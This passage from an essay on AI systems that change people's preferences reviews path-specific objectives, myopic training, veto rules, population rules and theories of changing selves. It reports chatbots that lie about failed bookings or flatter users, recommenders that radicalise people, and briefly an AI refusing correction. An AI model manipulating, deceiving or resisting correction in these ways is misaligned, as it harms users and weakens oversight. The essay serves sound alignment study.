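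The choice of safe shifts is harder to check. Ideally, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would compare users with people who could look at everything available and choose freely. Random recommendations are a rough substitute, and they aren't neutral, since in the simulation they moved users towards the part of the circle opposite the one the unpenalised recommenders favoured. A penalty also allows any influence whose gain in engagement exceeds the penalty, and it discourages a recommender from introducing someone to opera, even if they would come to love it.

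### Removing the reward for influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) lets a system affect people's preferences but removes its reward for doing so. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and people's preferences are a good example.

An action can increase a system's reward by several causal paths. If Alice's assistant picks a restaurant, she may be pleased because the food is good or because the choice has changed what she likes. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that don't pass through her preferences. To score an action a, the system simulates its consequences while Alice's preferences follow the course they would have taken after a default action ā:

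score(a) = U(a, Z(ā))

Here U is the total reward and Z is the delicate part of the world.

The path-specific simulation goes further than scoring outcomes by the preferences Alice would have had if left alone. Suppose those preferences would favour salad, but she would still often give in to burgers. An assistant that scores outcomes by those preferences could gain by putting the real Alice off burgers, since she would eat more salad. In the simulation, her tastes stay as they would have been, so she keeps eating burgers and the assistant gains nothing.

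In a small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. The path-specific agent evaluates the short route as though the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. If a random move knocks the person in, however, it then takes the short route.

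Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful. It probably is for ice cream, but it is less attractive when the delicate thing is someone's preferences. If a system accidentally got a person hooked on gambling, its objective would not discourage it from serving the habit, for the same reason that the replanning system never lets Bob recover.

The method also works only if side effects are usually harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but not if they fumble with it. Political preferences might be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. But if the articles a reader finds most interesting also radicalise them, a recommender will radicalise them simply by picking interesting articles.

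Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. They treated tastes as delicate but let the recommender earn users' loyalty. With three different baselines, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in tastes with little loss of accuracy. It did not stop the drift, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An earlier technique, which moves each recommender to different users at every step, caused less drift at first but eventually caused more, because it made the recommendations more accurate.

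The fixed model of preferences and current-RF optimisation are special cases of this method that hold people's preferences and the system's reward function, respectively, at their present value. The counterfactual learner is another special case, and its baseline comes from a default policy. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all three also depend on stability, which earlier work had not acknowledged.

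Using the method on real people would be difficult. The designer needs a causal diagram, a way to observe preferences and a prediction of how they would change under the default. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the path-specific effect, because the score combines the dinners that follow from one action with the preferences Alice would have had after another, and nobody can observe both together. A simulation can calculate the effect, but its accuracy depends on how well it models Alice.

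For chatbots, the method would help with some of the failures that Williams and colleagues found but not others. If the developer treated users' beliefs as delicate and took the ratings from users who had received an honest reply, lying about a failed booking would not increase the chatbot's reward. But the chatbot that encouraged drug use pleased people who already wanted encouragement, so removing the reward for changing users would make no difference. The method also would not prevent flattery from making people less willing to apologise, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, if users gave good ratings for the flattery itself.

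Hudson's method uses a similar trick, scoring each action as though the system would refuse correction, and it worked well on language models. But refusing correction is a single, clearly defined event, whereas a person's preferences can change in many ways that nobody records.

### Planning one step at a time

A cruder way to remove the reward for influence is to make the system optimise only the current step's reward. This needs no baseline or model of how people change, which is a big practical advantage. The system doesn't convert Bob, because it ignores the later gains from doing so. But if Bob is already converted, it shows him another conspiracy theory at every step.

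Making a system short-sighted also doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait. Carroll and colleagues suggest that chatbots are already trained short-sightedly when they are trained on ratings of single answers, as is usual, and this training still produces flattery. The approach also discourages help that takes time to work. For example, a short-sighted tutor has no reason to set a dull exercise today that makes next month's lessons easier.

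### Giving every possible self a veto

The last rule that Carroll and colleagues consider allows influence, but only if nobody the person could become would object. They call a plan unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the plan's expected total by the scores of state of mind θ. A state of mind is reachable if some plan could produce it. Among the plans that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. The rule never adds one self's points to another's, so it avoids the problem of whether 100 points mean the same to both Bobs.

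Sometimes the rule permits strong influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could talk them into either. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but both would agree with present-day Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The rule therefore allows the system to persuade Taylor into either career.

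The rule can easily forbid everything except doing nothing, as Bob's case shows. Over three steps, original Bob gives inaction 30 points. If the system shows him a single conspiracy theory, his total falls to −100 + 10 + 10 = −80. Each further one lowers it by another 110 points, so he vetoes every plan that includes any. Converted Bob would much prefer the conspiracy theories, but his support can't override a veto. This result seems right for Bob, but Diana's scores are identical, so the rule also forbids her personal trainer from ever nudging her off the couch.

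The veto also extends to selves that a person could become but never will. If an assistant could turn Alice into someone who detests vegetables, that version of Alice can veto salads even if nobody intends to create her. The rule therefore tends to become stricter as systems get better at changing people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all. This advice is reasonable for a system that recommends conspiracy content, but less so for an AI personal trainer.

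The rule can still let harmful influence through. The man from the earlier example drinks one unit of water a day but aims for two, and a system can frighten him into aiming for three and drinking two. Drinking two units brings him closer to a target of two, three or four than drinking one does, so every self approves. Yet he ends up anxious and still short of his target, and he rates his life lower than before.

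The veto fails here because each self compares only two amounts of water and ignores the harm of becoming more anxious. The anxious self is anxious under either plan, so that harm cancels out. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions also score changes from one state of mind to another. The man could then object to being frightened, even if he agreed that he ought to drink more.

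## Whose wishes count when people and populations change?

A rule that gives every possible self a veto needs a list of the people it covers, and so does a system that averages people's ratings. Births and deaths change who is on that list, and a powerful system could cause some of those changes, just as it can change what people want.

Hibbard listed some rules for deciding whose wishes count when people and populations change in an email of 7 June 2006, and later built most of them into his equations. Each rule removes a benefit that a system could get by changing the population, but each also has a drawback.

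### Births

In the equations, only people alive when the system makes a plan can rate it. Hibbard suggests that the designers could start with an explicit list of people, which avoids relying on a detector that might overlook someone. Parents or guardians give ratings on behalf of young children, so a couple with six young children supplies eight ratings.

Suppose 100 people rate their likely future at 0.6, and the system could create 900 new people who would rate any future at 1. If the newcomers' ratings counted, creating them would raise the average to 0.96 without improving the lives of the original 100. If the system fixes the list of people whose ratings count at the time it plans, the average stays at 0.6.

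The drawback is that people who don't exist yet matter only as far as people on the list care about them, so a plan could score well while leaving the great-grandchildren of today's population short of water. They would join the list eventually, but by then the water would be gone.

Letting newcomers join also restores some of the system's incentive to create contented people, because newcomers help judge everything that happens after they join. A system that learns the value of its actions from a long record could learn that creating such people leads to better scores later. The value-change filter might prevent this if it treats a change in members like a change in values.

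Hibbard averaged ratings instead of adding them up because he thought the number of people alone shouldn't matter. A total would favour 1,000 people at 0.1 over 100 people at 0.8, by 100 to 80. But while the list of people is fixed, averaging and adding rank every plan in the same order, because the average divides each total by the same number. So the fixed list, more than the averaging, keeps population size from affecting the choice. The two methods differ only when the size of the group changes, and then averaging is biased against adding anyone below the current average. Adding someone at 0.7 to a group that averages 0.8 lowers the average, even if that person is very glad to be alive.

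Averaging ratings also assumes that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's. Hibbard concedes that this assumption has no rigorous basis. He limits every rating to between 0 and 1, in the spirit of one person, one vote, so someone with a mild preference who uses the whole range counts as much as someone who stands to lose their home.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that equal weights can be unfair even when the ratings are comparable. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a system that averages their judgements of harm won't detect it either. They suggest giving more weight to the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the harm, or sometimes giving those people a veto. Either approach requires someone to decide who is affected.

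### Deaths

Suppose nine out of ten people rate their lives at 0.8 and the tenth rates theirs at 0.1. The average is 0.73. If the tenth person died and the system dropped them from the average, it would rise to 0.8, so the system would gain by letting them die. Hibbard therefore keeps the dead in the average with a rating of 0, so the death lowers it to 0.72.

This removes the gain, but it places little value on the unhappiest person's life. The system would still accept the death if the other nine people's ratings each rose by just over 0.011. Hibbard's equations reduce this problem by giving more weight to improvements at the bottom of the scale. For example, if the system took the square root of each rating before averaging, the other nine ratings would each have to rise by about 0.064.

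Hibbard also considered maximising the lowest rating, an idea he took from the political philosopher John Rawls. This doesn't work if the dead are rated 0, because after a single death the lowest rating would be 0 whatever the system did, and all plans would score the same.

A rating of 0 for the dead also implies that no life is worse than death. Under the 2006 rule, a system would have a reason to prolong a dying patient's agony even if the patient begged it to stop. The 2015 equations are less extreme if we take them literally, because the 0 applies to people who are dead at the date from which the judges are drawn. A patient who is alive today could give a rating of 0.4 to a future that includes their own death. On this reading, though, an unhappy person's main protection is their own wish to live, which is weak protection for someone who is severely depressed.

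Once someone has died, their rating is the same for every plan, so it can't affect the system's choices. The system would carry out Alice's will only because living people want it to honour wills.

### Who joins?

For later updates, Hibbard suggests that the list include everyone the previous members judge, by consensus, to be human, so that it can include beings created in new ways who deserve a say. He doesn't define consensus, and the definition matters a lot because each round of voting affects who votes in the next.

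Suppose 100 members have scores for mental ability spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each recognises anyone whose score is at least 80% of their own, and a simple majority decides who stays. The cut-off is then 80% of the median score.

| Round | Median score of voters | Lowest score that stays | Members left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 56 | 44 |
| 3 | 78 | 62 | 38 |
| Long run | 83 | 67 | 33 |

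Two thirds of the members lose their place even though nobody changes their standard. Each round removes the voters with the most inclusive standards, so the next round is stricter.

The group can also widen until it excludes its founders. In a hypothetical case, members decide by majority vote who belongs, and each recognises anyone within ten points of themselves on a scale of difference from present-day humans. A hundred founders at 0 unanimously admit 150 modified people at 10. The modified people then outvote the founders 150 to 100 to admit 300 digital people at 20. In the next round, only the founders and the modified people still recognise the founders, who lose their membership because that is only 250 of 550 votes.

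Requiring unanimity to admit or remove anyone would prevent both outcomes, but it would let a single member keep out a newborn. A softer rule might protect existing members and admit their children automatically, but its designers would still need to decide whether a thousand copies of a digital person count as a thousand members. Fixing the list removes the system's reason to create voters, but a political party or a company might have its own reasons to create them.

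Hibbard trusts the general population more than written rules, because a few people would have to interpret the rules. He acknowledges that slavery persisted in the United States for most of a century after its constitution established a democracy. That is a serious problem for this rule in particular, because the people whose wishes already counted were deciding whether other people's wishes would count.

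### Earlier selves

Similar questions arise within one life. The story of Derek, the reluctant poet, comes from a puzzle about Parfit's own life, quoted in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018). When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and this desire did not depend on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire, and the puzzle is whether it still gave him a reason to write poems.

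The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Most people would probably agree about the poems. But if past wishes never count, Alice's request that her assistant refuse her future orders for fast food stops counting as soon as she changes her mind, which is when she wanted it to apply.

Pettigrew argues that past wishes sometimes count. In his example, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. Her sacrifices helped her win a university place, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to what she wanted when she made them. He compares her to a young woman whose grandmother gave up a great deal for her education and hoped she would go to university.

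Unlike Blandine, the grandmother never gave up her hope. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's earlier selves didn't give up theirs either, because they ceased to exist while they still had that hope. This reply works only if a person really is a series of selves. He also argues that people who justly benefit from certain sacrifices are obliged to give some weight to the wishes of those who made them. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to similar principles, arguing that nobody can throw a book into your house and then demand payment for it. Late Alice might similarly object that early Alice's salads don't oblige her to give weight to early Alice's wishes.

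It also matters whether Alice's values have changed. Pettigrew considers a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants to call a priest. On Pettigrew's account, the man still holds his old values, but fear is interfering with his ability to act on them. A woman who converted after seeing a Michelangelo sculpture, well before she was dying, has changed her values and may call the priest. If Alice is only tempted by fast food, her assistant can refuse to order it because of what she values now, without giving any weight to her past wishes. But she would place the same order if her values had changed, so the assistant can't tell from the order alone which is true.

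### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. To choose between actions, the person adds up what these selves would think of each outcome:

V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) Σ_i α(s, i) U(s, i)

P(s | a) is the probability the person now assigns to outcome s if they choose action a. U(s, i) is the value that their self at time i places on that outcome, and α(s, i) is the weight given to that self.

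In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri is choosing between a career in the police and one in conservation. She values conformity slightly more than making her own decisions. As she is now, conservation would suit her and police work would frustrate her, but she expects that police work would make her value conformity more. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that her present self gives a police career 4 and her later self would give it 9, while both selves would give conservation 8. The police career has the higher weighted average only if her later self gets more than 80% of the weight.

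Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory gives Aneri little help with the weights, since rationality requires only that they add up to one. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of our present memories and values. Burri tests this on Fernando, who can make a binding choice to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The suggestion favours charity. But for Burri's Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later, it favours portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably side with her later self because its values are morally better, which Pettigrew's theory permits but doesn't require.

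The weights are even harder to set when a system can create the later selves. In the formula, converted Bob gets weight only in outcomes where he exists. Leaving Bob alone scores 10 per step, and converting him scores −100(1 − w) + 100w, where w is the weight of his converted self. Conversion scores higher if w is above 0.55. Weighting selves by their similarity to the present one would protect Bob from a sudden conversion. It would protect him less from a gradual conversion if the system recalculated the weights at every step, because each new Bob would resemble the last.

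Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a person isn't just a collection of moments. Alice makes plans, keeps promises and regrets things as one person, and a weighted vote among her selves leaves that out.

### Asking the later self

Pettigrew came to this subject after struggling for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He had watched friends become parents and start to prefer time with their children to time with their friends, so he thought his own values might change too. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change a person's values in this way personally transformative.

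This causes trouble for the weighted sum because calculating it requires knowing what the later self will value. Burri mentions objections by Paul and Sarah Moss that we can never adequately predict how a wholly new experience would change our outlook. An assistant with data on thousands of new parents might predict Alice's later values better than she could. But even with a perfect prediction of what she would come to value, she would still have to decide whether those values should guide her now.

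Later approval of a choice also doesn't show that the choice was right. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around the age of 40. If she waits three months, there is no risk. But if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait. It still seems clear that she should wait.

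Later regret isn't decisive either. Another of Pettigrew's characters is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would find the book disappointing and wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had.

In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses a similar worry raised by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A common test of a nudge's legitimacy is whether the person approves of it afterwards, but they may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Alice's assistant would pass this test after soothing her worries about her health.

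### An idealised self

Perhaps the assistant should aim at what Alice would want if she knew more and thought more clearly, rather than at what she actually wants at any particular time. Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward, because it scores every step by one reward function that the designer considers correct. One example they give is Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (2004), which relies on what people would want after reflection.

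Idealisation corrects mistaken beliefs, but two fully informed Alices could still disagree about whether to live by rules or enjoy their food. The designer then has to choose between them. Some philosophers would reply that one set of values is objectively correct, but Pettigrew thinks this view would have to be implausibly strong to solve the problem.

Carroll and colleagues add that an assistant could still influence a person harmfully even if it followed the wishes of the right self. If the Derek whose wishes it follows thinks highly of a poet's life, the assistant will push the actual Derek into that life, and he will hate it.

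### How the change came about

Another approach is to judge how a person's values change instead of choosing which self's wishes count. Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that human values are malleable. The essay is part of *The Value Change Problem*, a series whose main claim is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

On this account, legitimacy depends on how far people direct the change themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. Suppose a man is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he keeps going to concerts and comes to love it. A woman comes to love jazz because she has joined a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. They end up with the same taste, but only the man's change is clearly legitimate. A change caused by a recommender system that keeps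 showing someone jazz videos falls somewhere in between.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes a paradox, adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson, about whether people can direct changes in their own values. If the new values follow from the old ones, the person hasn't really changed, and if they don't, the person didn't bring about the change. Callard's solution is that people can be guided by the values they are trying to acquire. The man at the concerts is guided by a love of jazz that he doesn't fully have yet.

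On this account, the soothing is wrong because Alice didn't choose to care less about her health and couldn't redirect a process she hadn't noticed. The account also gives a reason to object to an assistant that keeps refusing her burgers after she has thought carefully and changed her mind.

Self-direction is difficult to use as a test of legitimate change when nobody can stop the change halfway. New parents can't return to their old lives if they dislike what they are becoming, yet few people would call parenthood an illegitimate change. Children direct very little of their own upbringing. People who start taking antidepressants usually choose to, but they may have little idea how their wants will change. Self-direction seems to be one important consideration among several.

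### A good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. Preferences change, and they can also adapt to bad circumstances, as when people stop wanting what an oppressive society won't let them have. Satisfying those preferences would help keep people in those circumstances. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead want an assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, and to treat people's preferences as information about how to do that.

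In their view, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person values and helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It recognises that someone's values can matter more than their latest request, and lets those values grow without manipulating them. It also refuses to harm other people. When Alice asks for fast food, the assistant might remind her of what she said before, ask whether something has changed, and then respect her answer.

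This is close to how sensible people treat their friends, and developers can train for it by asking people to judge whether an assistant behaved well. But the standard allows only "normatively acceptable" kinds of change, and the hardest part is still deciding which kinds those are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate the standards.

### Rules for how preferences form

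Kanwal and Tran try to make such standards precise. Under their proposal, Constructive Alignment, a system pursues its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, subject to limits on how it may change the person. They propose five limits, which they call meta-preferences. The table applies them to the assistant that soothed Alice.

| Meta-preference | What it requires | The soothing assistant |
|---|---|---|
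| Inner coherence | Short-term wants, goals and values don't stay in conflict | Passes, because Alice no longer feels torn |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person wouldn't prefer a readily available alternative | Passes, because she is satisfied |
| Bounded influence | Preferences don't move too far from a baseline | Fails if the shift is large enough |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't grow | Fails if she now underestimates the risks |
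| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it protects their future options | Probably fails if her health gets worse |

The first two would favour the soothing. Kanwal and Tran intend coherence to mean that everyday goals support a person's deeper commitments, but their formula measures only disagreement. That disagreement falls just as much when Alice gives up a commitment as when she keeps it.

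Much therefore depends on bounded influence. This constraint measures the distance at each step between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under a baseline, and limits both the distance at any one step and the sum over all steps. A lasting change counts again at every step, so the limit on the sum is stricter than it looks. If Alice's assistant permanently shifts her tastes by 0.1 and the total limit is 2, the assistant reaches the limit after 20 weekly steps, even if she is delighted with the change.

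The formula can also be too lenient because it compares averages. A system equally likely to make Alice much more or much less anxious could leave her expected anxiety unchanged, and the formula would then count no influence. Comparing the full distributions of possible outcomes would fix this.

Kanwal and Tran suggest different baselines for different uses. For an educational system, the baseline could be the influence of a human tutor, which would allow far more change than a baseline of no intervention would. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, violence or discrimination. They would apply stricter requirements to systems with more influence, so a program that suggests a film once a week wouldn't need the full approach.

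### Standards that drift

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their five meta-preferences are value judgements and not uniquely correct. The same is true of the rules for membership, the weights on different selves and the definition of a legitimate change. People may later change their minds about these judgements, perhaps under the influence of the systems they are judging.

Suppose 80% of people now say that an assistant that soothes away someone's worries is manipulating them, and only 30% say so after ten years of living with such assistants. They may have learned that the soothing is mostly harmless, or they may just have got used to it. We can't tell which from the survey, and any standard we use to decide could have drifted in the same way.

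A standard can be useful even if it might be wrong. The cult fails almost any plausible standard, and writing a standard down lets people see when it changes and argue about why. Negotiation also lets people who dislike a standard object to it, though many of them may first ask their AI assistants what to think, which could influence their objections.
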